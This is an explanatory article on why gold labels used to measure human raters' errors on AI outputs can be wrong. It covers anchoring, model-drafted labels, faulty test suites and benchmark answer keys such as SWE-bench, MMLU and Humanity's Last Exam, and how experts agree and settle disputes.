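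Training on human approval might make this shared weakness worse. In Hosking and colleagues' data, crowdworkers' ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same quality rating. This evidence is preliminary, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, because the models also differed in other ways. But if training does make outputs more assertive, s could rise even if the same gold labellers work just as carefully.

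Academic training may not protect people from being impressed by style. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three communication science researchers evaluate answers from four chatbots in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written which answer. The evaluators tended to reward dense answers and large numbers of references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. One complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief. In the last round, one question was about changes in a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist. Gemini noted this but listed changes anyway, and no evaluator objected.

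The study is mostly qualitative, and two analysts from the same research team decided which references were poor and which answers were misleading. Gemini's answer about the charter, for example, is arguably a reasonable attempt to help. The analysts rated the answers before they saw the evaluators' comments, so the evaluators couldn't influence those ratings, but both groups could still have shared a preference for long answers.

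Hiding whether an output came from before or after training removes the labellers' expectations about it but leaves the fluent prose in place. To remove the prose, one person can rewrite the output as a list of plain factual claims, and an expert who has not seen the original can check each claim. The list must keep qualifications such as "probably", or the expert will judge a stronger claim than the model made. This method works for factual accuracy but not for qualities such as clarity, which depend on the prose.

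### Seeing a verdict before giving one

Gold labellers sometimes see the model's argument for its answer, an AI judge's score, or the rater's verdict alongside the output. If any of these is wrong, it can lead them to make the same mistake, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

AI suggestions can strongly sway even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These figures don't include ratings made without a suggestion, so some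 of the difference may come from correct suggestions helping radiologists rather than wrong ones misleading them.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI, and found that the AI's false positives swayed inexperienced readers much more than very experienced ones. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called them unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. For very experienced readers, the share was 63.3% either way. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the study can't rule out a modest effect on very experienced readers.

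Researchers could try to solve the problem by not telling raters that a suggestion came from an AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether the stated source of a suggestion affected the scores given by 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's work with every answer already marked right or wrong, plus a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The fair score was either 8 or 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the proposed score came from either a colleague or an AI system, and the teacher then gave their own score.

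When the proposed score was too harsh, teachers' scores were 22% further from the fair score if the proposal carried the AI label. When the proposed score was a too-lenient 5, which corresponds to a false pass, teachers' scores were nearly two points from the fair score on average, and the label made no significant difference. Every teacher saw a proposed score, so the experiment can't show how much of this was due to anchoring and how much to the teachers' own generosity. But it gives no reason to think that removing the AI label would reduce false passes.

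Recording a verdict before seeing anyone else's prevents the expert from anchoring. The expert can solve a maths problem before looking at the model's answer. The expert has to read an essay or a plan to judge it, but can do so without seeing scores, the model's defence of its work or the rater's opinion.

Anchoring is hard to rule out afterwards. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, the experts who set the reference diagnoses knew the AI's outputs. Before they reached consensus, 112 lesions had conflicting assessments, and the experts found 4 high-risk lesions that the AI had missed. These figures suggest that the experts were not simply copying the AI, but they don't show how often the experts accepted an AI error. The study acknowledges that the process remained open to bias.

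### Labels that start as a model's draft

To save time, researchers may have an AI model draft the gold labels and ask people to correct them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how this changes the labels in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to tag 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccines in New York with themes such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote, and a tag counted as gold if at least three of them chose it.

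Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's tags against these gold labels using F1, a measure of overlap that is 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who saw no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's tags as suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way, though neither model had changed. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how often they accepted them.

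The annotators also agreed with each other more when GPT-4's tags were already highlighted. In the unaided group, only 8% of GPT-4's tags were chosen by all five annotators, compared with 38% when the tags were highlighted. A researcher who used agreement to check label quality would therefore have preferred the labels that GPT-4 had influenced.

The task was subjective, so some of the suggested tags may have been improvements, and specialists might have resisted the suggestions more. *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar increase in agreement among eye specialists who marked signs of diabetic disease on retinal photographs. When three senior specialists worked by hand, the areas they marked overlapped by an average of 16%. When one of them and two junior specialists corrected a shared AI draft, the overlap was 71%, and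 they kept over 90% of the lesions in the draft. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the second phase used only 16 images and partly different people.

Drafts don't always have this effect. For *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists labelled 893 cancer reports with a language model's draft, and 196 of the same reports without it. Agreement, measured by kappa, differed by only 0.015 on average with and without the draft. A draft probably has less room to sway people when they extract details from a pathology report than when they decide what a conversation is about. Anyone who uses drafts can run the same check by having people label a random subset without them.

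Drafts can also make labels more accurate. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a randomized study of clinical research staff in which AI assistance improved accuracy and agreement and cut the median annotation time from 428 to 242 seconds. But more accurate gold labels can give a worse estimate of rater error. Suppose raters accept 20% of incorrect outputs. If unaided gold labellers accept 10% of incorrect outputs, independently of the raters, the measured false positive rate is correct, at 20%. If gold labellers with an AI draft accept only 5%, but the raters accept all of those outputs too, the measured rate falls to 15/95, or about 16%. The measured perception gap, however, would be more accurate with the AI draft.

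Using a different company's model for the draft may not prevent shared mistakes. When Schroeder and colleagues treated GPT-4's tags as the gold labels, Llama scored 0.62, compared with 0.44 against tags from unaided people. Llama's tags were closer to GPT-4's than to those people's, so a draft from one model could contain some of the other's mistakes. Labelling without a draft avoids this problem.

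### Relying on the same source

Raters and gold labellers who work separately can still make the same errors if they rely on the same information. If both check a model's claims against the same outdated product manual, they will both accept claims that used to be true.

Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues found that some of the tiny lesions their specialists had marked were dust on the camera lens, which appeared at the same coordinates in photographs of different patients. An expert who looked more carefully at a single photograph might never have discovered the mistake. The researchers later found 1,767 such specks in 638 images.

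Blinding doesn't remove this shared error, because each person can make the same mistake on their own. The gold labeller needs a different source of information, such as the current manual or a test of the product itself. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviews AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth on X-rays. It similarly says that experts who label the same X-ray the AI reads can provide a suitable reference for whether the image shows a dark area, but not for whether the patient has the disease. A 3D scan read by someone who hasn't seen the X-ray is an independent reference, though it still misses about a tenth of the cases that tissue examination finds.

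If no second source is available, researchers can make a narrower claim. A study whose raters and gold labellers use the same manual can measure how often raters fail to notice that an answer contradicts the manual, but not how often they accept a false answer.

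## How answer keys and automated tests go wrong

Automated tests and answer keys written in advance avoid some of the mistakes that raters share with experts who read the same prose, because a confident tone doesn't affect a test and the key's writer hasn't seen the model's answer. But tests and keys fail in other ways. Since 2022, researchers have audited several widely used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Some audits found mostly false passes, which tend to hide rater error, and others found mostly false fails, which exaggerate it.

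### How a test suite labels a program

A test suite, which is a collection of unit tests, gives a program the gold label "correct" if the program passes every test and "incorrect" if it fails any.

Suppose a program must return the largest number in a list. It starts with a maximum of 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. It returns 9 for the list 3, 9, 4 and 7 for the list 7, so it passes a suite made of those two tests. For the list −5, −2, it returns 0 instead of −2. Unless the suite includes a list with only negative numbers, the program gets a false pass. A hurried rater may not think of negative numbers either, and the study then counts the rater's approval as correct. A longer suite would help, but there are infinitely many possible lists, so a program can still fail on one that nobody tested.

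False fails often happen because a test accepts only one of several correct outputs. Suppose the task is to find two numbers in the list 1, 9, 4, 6 that add up to 10, and the test accepts only "1, 9". A program that returns "4, 6" has solved the task but fails the test. The remedy is a checker, a small program that tests for the required properties instead of a particular output. Here, it would confirm that both numbers are in the list and add up to 10.

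Listing every acceptable output is often impossible. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, give the example of ordering tasks so that each comes after its prerequisites. Ten tasks with no prerequisites can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Such problems are common in programming competitions. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, found that 25.4% of the problems they collected needed a more flexible check than comparing text directly.

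A program must pass every test, so adding a test can only turn passes into fails. Sound tests catch incorrect programs that would otherwise pass, but faulty tests can fail correct ones. If 1% of tests are faulty in this way and the faults are independent, a suite of 100 tests has a 63% chance of containing at least one faulty test. A longer suite therefore isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Incorrect programs that pass

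Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) checked for false passes by hand in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, a paper on an early AI system for solving programming competition problems. From each of several problem collections, they picked 50 problems that a small version of the model had solved according to the tests, and examined one passing program per problem.

| Collection | Average tests per problem | Programs sampled per problem | Passing programs that were incorrect | Incorrect or too slow |
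|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 200 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 204 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

The team compiled CodeContests themselves. They made the extra tests by altering existing inputs, for example by changing a number slightly or swapping letters. They kept a new input only if 30 programs known to be correct all gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems with very few tests, so the extra tests may not account for the whole fall from 62% to 4%. The 4% is 2 programs out of a sample of 50, so the true share could be above 10%.

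These percentages do not apply to a single program from a typical model. The audited programs came from a weak model that had many attempts at each problem: 200 for HumanEval, 10,000 for APPS and a million for CodeContests. As an invented example, suppose a weak model writes 10,000 programs for one problem and only 10 are correct. If the tests catch 99.85% of the incorrect ones, about 15 get through, so 15 of the 25 passing programs are wrong, or 60%. If a stronger model writes 5,000 correct programs out of 10,000, the same tests let through 7 or 8 incorrect ones, and only about 0.15% of the passing programs are wrong. (In practice, a stronger model's mistakes may be subtler and harder for the tests to catch.)

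Choosing only "solved" problems adds to the effect. If a model can't solve a problem but one of its 10,000 programs passes the tests anyway, the problem counts as solved, and the program the researchers examine must be wrong.

Researchers sometimes cite the 60% figure without these conditions. He et al., for instance, write that 60% of programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong, but don't mention how many attempts the model had. Applying that figure to a rater study with one program per problem would probably greatly overestimate the false passes.

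Whether a slow program counts as a false pass depends on what the raters were asked to judge. On CodeContests with the added tests, 42% of the examined programs gave correct answers but took too long for the competition. The gold label "correct" is right for these programs if raters were asked only whether a program gives the right answers. If they were asked whether it would succeed in the competition, the label is a false pass, and a rater who rejected one of these programs for being slow would be wrongly counted as making an error.

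Li and colleagues examined only programs that had passed, so their audit could not detect false fails. The false passes they found would make the measured perception gap too small, and the measured false positive rate too low if raters tend to accept the same programs.

### Stronger tests

Random test inputs often fail to expose slow programs. In an example from He and colleagues, a program must add up the distances from the root of a tree (a branching network that grows from a single point) to every other point. A naive program walks each path separately, which is fast enough on a random tree because most points lie close to the root. It is far too slow on a tree that is one long chain, but a random generator will almost never produce one.

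He and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o, a language model, to describe plausible flawed solutions to each problem and then write code that generates inputs that would make those solutions fail. The resulting collection, HardTests, has tests for 26,600 problems. To measure its accuracy, they had three models write ten programs each for 1,253 competition problems and treated the competition websites' official verdicts as correct. They also used human submissions to 800 problems. The next table compares HardTests with TACO, an older collection whose test inputs a language model wrote directly. The table covers the third of four difficulty bands.

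| Who wrote the programs | TACO: passing programs that were incorrect | TACO: correct programs that failed | HardTests: passing programs that were incorrect | HardTests: correct programs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 46% | 35% | 29% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 33% | 26% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 25% | 6% | 7% |
| People | 24% | 21% | 26% | 6% |

On the models' programs, the stronger tests rejected fewer correct programs and accepted fewer incorrect ones than TACO. On human programs, they also rejected fewer correct ones but accepted slightly more incorrect ones. He et al. attribute the stronger tests' advantage on weaker models to slow programs. They report that 30.0% of the models' incorrect programs failed because they ran out of time, compared with 14.9% of people's.

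The accuracy of a given suite depends heavily on who wrote the programs. Among programs that pass TACO's tests, the share that are wrong is five times as high for the smallest model as for GPT-4o. This can even reverse the effect on the perception gap. Correct programs that pass make up a share π(1 − β) of all programs. If v is the share of passing programs that are incorrect, then

measured correctness = π(1 − β) / (1 − v)

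The error rates He and colleagues measured for TACO multiply true correctness by about 1.22 for the smallest model and about 0.82 for GPT-4o. As a hypothetical example, suppose training moves a model from the smallest model's error rates to GPT-4o's, and raises its true correctness from 20% to 50%. Measured correctness then rises only from about 24% to 41%. The measured perception gap is 4 points too small before training and 9 points too large afterwards, so it appears to grow by 13 points even if the true gap hasn't changed.

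Wang and colleagues measured how accurately the CodeContests test suites classify 1.72 million competition submissions with known verdicts, across 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of the problems, the tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests followed their problem's rules. For example, a problem about ordering tasks might promise that no task is its own prerequisite, even indirectly, while a generated input contains such a loop. No valid order exists for that input, so a correct program may crash or print nonsense. CodeContests also had no checkers for problems with several valid outputs.

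This finding is compatible with the 4% from the AlphaCode audit. That audit covered only programs that had passed, and its problems came from a small set that Li and colleagues had set aside for evaluation, whereas nearly all of CodeContests is training data. He and colleagues found that CodeContests-style tests rejected far fewer correct programs, between 10% and 14% on average for the three models. But they used a different selection of problems and had to recreate the tests for just over half of them.

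If a rater study used the original CodeContests tests, most label errors on the affected problems would be false fails, where the tests reject a correct program, and the study would overestimate rater error. Researchers can find most of these problems with little effort by running a few programs known to be correct, then drop any problem whose tests reject those programs.

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to replace the tests. One agent writes a program that generates inputs, another writes a validator that rejects inputs that break the rules, and a third writes checkers. In the largest version, nearly twice as many problems had tests that accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones. Some invalid inputs remain because the agent that writes the validator can overlook a rule.

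The "known" verdicts in both studies came from the competition websites, which also run test suites. Professional problem setters usually write these suites carefully, but they make mistakes. Wang and colleagues mention an incorrect test for a problem in the 2007 world finals of a major student competition.

### Tests taken from real software projects

False fails are more likely on everyday programming tasks than on competition problems, because everyday tasks often lack precise rules about inputs and outputs. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from open-source Python projects. The model is given a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code at the time, and has to make the change. The project's own programmers wrote the tests to check their version of the change, so the tests can fail a different solution that is equally good.

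In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, which covered the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

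In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that the task didn't require. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, the original programmers fixed three bugs in one function with a single change, but the task described only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

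Both kinds of fault cause false fails, so a study that used these tests as gold labels would overstate rater error. OpenAI chose tasks that a model tended to fail, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose may also have faults, and most false passes would be among them because models usually passed them.

A faulty task also doesn't reject every correct solution. If strict tests affect 20% of tasks and reject half of the correct solutions to each, the overall false fail rate is 10%. The share of correct solutions rejected can differ between models, because some have seen the original solution in their training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly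 ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter.

Memorised solutions can therefore distort a comparison of models before and after training. Suppose half of each model's programs are correct, but the tests wrongly reject 20% of the older model's correct programs and only 10% of the newer one's, because the newer model has memorised the names the tests require. Measured correctness rises from 40% to 45%, although actual correctness stays at 50%. If raters approve the same share of programs each time, the measured perception gap shrinks by 5 points.

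After the 2026 audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and marked 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. In the other, five engineers examined each task and identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. The engineers judged each task before seeing the AI's analysis, which reduces the risk of anchoring. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not marked.

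Most of the faults in SWE-bench Pro again cause false fails, because the tests were too strict or the instructions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. But in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review, the main fault was that the tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. This was the largest difference between the two reviews. A researcher who relied only on the AI-assisted review might therefore underestimate how often the gold labels hide rater error.

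According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models copied solutions from the projects' revision histories. Copying is a serious problem for measuring a model's ability but a smaller one for measuring rater error, because a rater who approves a copied solution that works is still right.

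### How answer keys come to be wrong

An answer key can be wrong even when the question looks simple. The person who writes the key can be mistaken about the answer or copy it incorrectly. The answer can also change later, or be correct in only one country.

The answer key for MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, has all of these problems. Students collected the questions from freely available websites. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions in each subject. The experts first judged whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether that option matched the key. They looked for each question's original source where they could, but used their own expertise to make the final decision.

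From these checks, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty:

| Fault | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% |
| Key gives the wrong option | 1.42% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

The faults are concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and 33 had the wrong option in the key. Many of those questions were easy, so the errors probably arose when the answers were extracted from a textbook. In college chemistry, the software that collected the questions sometimes split a long question in two and made the second half option A, which pushed the original option D off the list.

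Other keys were right only under conditions that the question didn't state. Questions on law and accounting assume American rules without mentioning them, and some machine learning questions rely on knowledge that is now out of date. Two reputable sources gave conflicting answers to a question about how much corruption Ethiopians saw in their political parties in 2013.

A wrong key causes both false fails and false passes. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions whose keys are all wrong, and 70 of its answers are correct. All 70 fail. If the 30 incorrect answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, 10 match the key and pass, so the model scores 10% instead of 70%. With the same even spread, false fails outnumber false passes for any model that does better than guessing. Questions with two correct options add more false fails, because the key accepts only one. Only questions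 with no correct option clearly add false passes instead, since any answer that matches the key is wrong.

Overall, MMLU's keys would make raters look worse than they are. The effect is small for most subjects but grows as models improve. As a rough calculation, suppose a model is actually right 90% of the time and, on questions with two correct options, picks the one missing from the key half the time. Per 100 answers, about 10 are actually wrong and another 2 are correct but marked wrong under the key. So about one in six of the answers marked wrong is actually correct, even though only 3% of the questions have a wrong key or a second correct option.

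The distortion is severe in virology, where Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, scored 57% on all the questions and 93% on those without faults. If a rater had approved all the correct answers and no others, most of the difference between these scores could have appeared as a perception gap.

Some models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions in law and formal logic as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have seen the questions and keys during training. A model that repeats a wrong key from memory is marked correct. If it also argues persuasively for the wrong option, any rater who accepts it is marked correct too, and the rater's error isn't counted.

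The auditors' own labels are not perfect either. In the five subjects where Gema and colleagues measured agreement between annotators, Cohen's kappa for whether a question was faulty ranged from 0.64 to 1.0. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports an independent relabelling of high school mathematics questions, 100 of which Gema and colleagues had also checked. The two sets of labels agreed on 99 of those 100. On the remaining question, one of Gema and colleagues' experts had accidentally replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one. Gema and colleagues list only one wrong key for that subject, so the only fault they reported there may be this expert's mistake.

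### Questions chosen because models fail them

Benchmark creators often want questions that current models can't answer. Selecting for difficulty also selects for wrong answer keys, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 30 of them have a wrong key. The creators keep only the questions on which a strong model's answer doesn't match the key. The model answers 80% of the 970 questions with correct keys correctly, so 194 of those remain. On the other 30, its answer matches the wrong key only 10% of the time, so 27 remain. Filtering alone has raised the share of wrong keys from 3% to 12%.

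Something like this may have happened with *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions written by subject experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research. The audit covered all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. One of FutureHouse's agents compared each answer with the scientific literature, and independent experts also took part. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. For the remaining 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation.

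Ríos traces the errors to the way the creators selected questions that frontier models failed. Light checking probably contributed. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. A few minutes may be enough to see that a question is difficult and well written, but not to repeat a calculation or search the literature.

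The 30% error rate is uncertain, because published papers can be wrong and a question's author may know of newer work. Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, later checked a health-related subset itself and found an error rate of 18%. Neither figure necessarily applies to the rest of the benchmark. In mathematics, for example, a reviewer can often check an answer by working through the problem, without relying on experimental results that later studies may overturn.

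Wrong keys on short-answer questions mostly cause false fails, because an incorrect answer is unlikely to match an incorrect key by chance. As with other false fails, the distortion is worse for stronger models. If 20% of the keys are wrong and no incorrect answer matches them, about 2% of fails are false for a model that is truly right 10% of the time. For a model that is truly right 70% of the time, almost a third of fails are false.

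Mathematics benchmarks have needed corrections too, including FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems. If a correction fixed errors in 40% of a benchmark's problems, that figure alone wouldn't show which way the errors had skewed the labels. A wrong final answer in the key would mostly cause false fails, whereas an error in the problem statement might leave the question without a correct answer. Anyone who had used the earlier version to measure rater error would need to rescore the same verdicts against the corrected key and leave out problems whose wording had changed, since the raters had judged answers to a different question.

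## How experts disagree and how adjudication settles it

The experts who audited MMLU and SWE-bench Pro did not always agree on which questions or tasks were faulty, and they had no better answer key to consult. The same problem arises whenever experts supply the gold labels. Researchers can still learn something about the experts' accuracy from how often the experts agree, and can combine conflicting labels into one that is usually more accurate than a single expert's.

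### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Suppose two experts mark outputs as correct or incorrect. Each has the same chance p of being right about any output, and their errors are independent. Both are right with probability p², and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². With only two labels to choose from, two experts who are both wrong also agree. The share of outputs on which they agree is therefore

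A = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for p gives

p = [1 + √(2A − 1)] / 2

Two experts who agree on 71% of outputs would each be right about 82% of the time. With 80% agreement, each would be right 89% of the time, and with 90% agreement, 95%. (The equation has a second solution, which is 18% when A is 71%. Two experts who were wrong 82% of the time would agree just as often, but researchers normally assume that experts do better than a coin toss.)

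The experts may not be equally accurate. A flawless expert and one who is right 71% of the time would also agree on 71% of outputs. Adding a third expert makes it possible to tell them apart, because any two experts i and j with independent errors satisfy

2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

With three experts, the agreement rates of the three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If Ana and Ben agree on 81.5% of outputs, Ana and Chloe on 72.5%, and Ben and Chloe on 67.5%, then Ana is right 95% of the time, Ben 85% and Chloe 75%.

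All of this assumes that the experts' errors are independent, which fails if some outputs are harder than others. Suppose half of the outputs are so easy that both experts always get them right, and the other half are so hard that both experts guess. They agree on all the easy outputs and half of the hard ones, or 75% overall. The formula then gives an accuracy of 85%, but each expert is right only 75% of the time.

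Even if two experts' errors aren't independent, their agreement rate still limits how high their average accuracy can be. Whenever they disagree on a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree on 71 of 100 outputs, they make at least 29 mistakes between them, so their average accuracy can't be above 85.5%. Agreement doesn't set a useful lower limit on accuracy, though, because two experts who trust the same outdated manual could agree on 98% of outputs and both be wrong about a fifth of them.

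HealthBench, a benchmark of AI answers to health questions, has enough expert labels for these calculations. Physicians judged whether each answer met criteria on matters such as emergency referrals. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements of 29,511 cases and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Nearly all cases had two physicians, so the agreement rate, A, is about 77.5%. The formula gives an accuracy of 87% for each physician, and average accuracy can't be above 89%, whatever the pattern of errors. But because physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, Cohen's kappa is only about 0.37.

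Borgohain and Mariathas also cite HealthBench's own, lower range for agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%. It is probably lower because HealthBench uses macro F1, which gives the rarer "not met" label as much weight as the common "met" label. Physicians' macro F1 scores against each other range from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes.

The formula doesn't apply to every kind of expert judgement. In *GDPval*, experts ranked pieces of work against each other, and two experts can rank equally good reports differently without either making a mistake. The project also released an automated grader, which can likewise differ from the experts' rankings without being wrong.

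Benchmark creators sometimes use expert agreement to choose questions. GPQA is a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or studying for a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting problems they recognised in retrospect. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, despite having web access and spending over half an hour per question on average. Some of the experts' answers may have been marked wrong because of mistakes in the question writer's key.

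GPQA Diamond consists of 198 questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly. How many wrong answer keys this two-expert rule removes depends on whether the experts share the question writer's mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of keys are wrong, and each expert is right 65% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. Both experts match a correct key 42% of the time and a wrong key 1.4% of the time, so only about 0.4% of the surviving keys are wrong. But if a common misconception leads each expert to the writer's wrong option half of the time, both match a wrong key 25% of the time, and about 6% of the surviving keys are wrong. In both cases, the experts agree on every surviving question because the rule removed those on which they differed.

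### Majority votes and shared mistakes

A majority vote of three experts is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each expert is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three experts is right 93.9% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 97.3% of the time.

Voting improves accuracy less when the experts trained together or use the same sources. Suppose three experts share a false belief that makes them all wrong on 10% of outputs. Their errors on the other 90% are independent, and each expert is right on 85% of outputs overall.

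| | Independent errors | Shared mistake on 10% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each expert | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement between any two experts | 74.5% | 90.6% |
| Accuracy of each expert according to the formula | 85% | 95% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of three | 93.9% | 89.2% |

The shared mistake removes more than half of the benefit of voting. But it makes the experts agree more, so a researcher who chose the panel with higher agreement would get the less accurate vote. Adding experts with the same false belief wouldn't help much, because their vote could never be right more than 90% of the time.

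When graders choose among more than two labels, there may be no majority. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists graded each photograph of the retina on a five-point scale of diabetic eye disease. All three gave the same grade to 56% of the images, only two agreed on 39%, and all three differed on the remaining 5%.

### Adjudication step by step

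Suppose two pharmacists label an AI's advice that a particular patient can safely combine two medicines. Each first labels it without seeing the other's label or the rater's verdict, since either could anchor their judgment. Researchers should save these first labels even if the pharmacists later change their minds, because they can estimate accuracy from agreement only when the labels were made separately.

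If one pharmacist marks the advice correct and the other incorrect, they exchange reasons. The second pharmacist might point out that the patient has kidney disease, which the first had overlooked. Each then labels the advice again. If they still disagree, a third pharmacist or a larger panel examines the case, ideally before reading the earlier arguments. If that doesn't produce a defensible answer, the researchers record the case as unsettled.

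Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, tested structured adjudication on sleep recordings. They divided 36 sleep experts into 12 panels of three and gave each panel one night's recording. Each expert first worked alone, assigning every 30-second segment to one of five sleep stages. The panel members then took turns reviewing the segments on which they disagreed. For each decision, they had to cite a rule from the official guidelines and indicate how far the evidence satisfied it. Later reviewers could read earlier reviewers' reasons but didn't know who had written them.

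The panels initially disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 segments, or 44%. After three rounds, 1,667 of these, more than a third, remained unresolved. Full agreement rose from 56% to 84% of all segments. The procedure may explain some of the remaining disputes, because each expert reviewed them only once and the first reviewer had no chance to respond to the other two.

Some causes of disagreement were easier to overcome than others. Panels whose members had different levels of experience disagreed more often at first and resolved fewer of their disagreements. Experts also disagreed more often when they had scaled the signals on their screens differently, but this had no detectable effect on whether they resolved the disagreement. They disagreed more about segments with complex brain signals too, but resolved these disagreements more readily.

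The strongest predictor of an unresolved dispute was disagreement about whether a particular feature, especially slow brain waves, was present. This finding is partly circular because the experts had to cite a rule for the stage they chose, and rules for different stages involve different features. Experts who stuck to different stages would therefore usually cite different features.

The sleep study had no independent measure of the true sleep stage, so the rise in agreement doesn't show that the labels became more accurate. Schaekermann and colleagues do cite two earlier experiments with known answers, in which crowdworkers became more accurate by exchanging arguments. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) also concludes that discussion can improve accuracy. In these experiments, crowdworkers classified text. Experts may be less willing to change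 their minds, or may change them for worse reasons.

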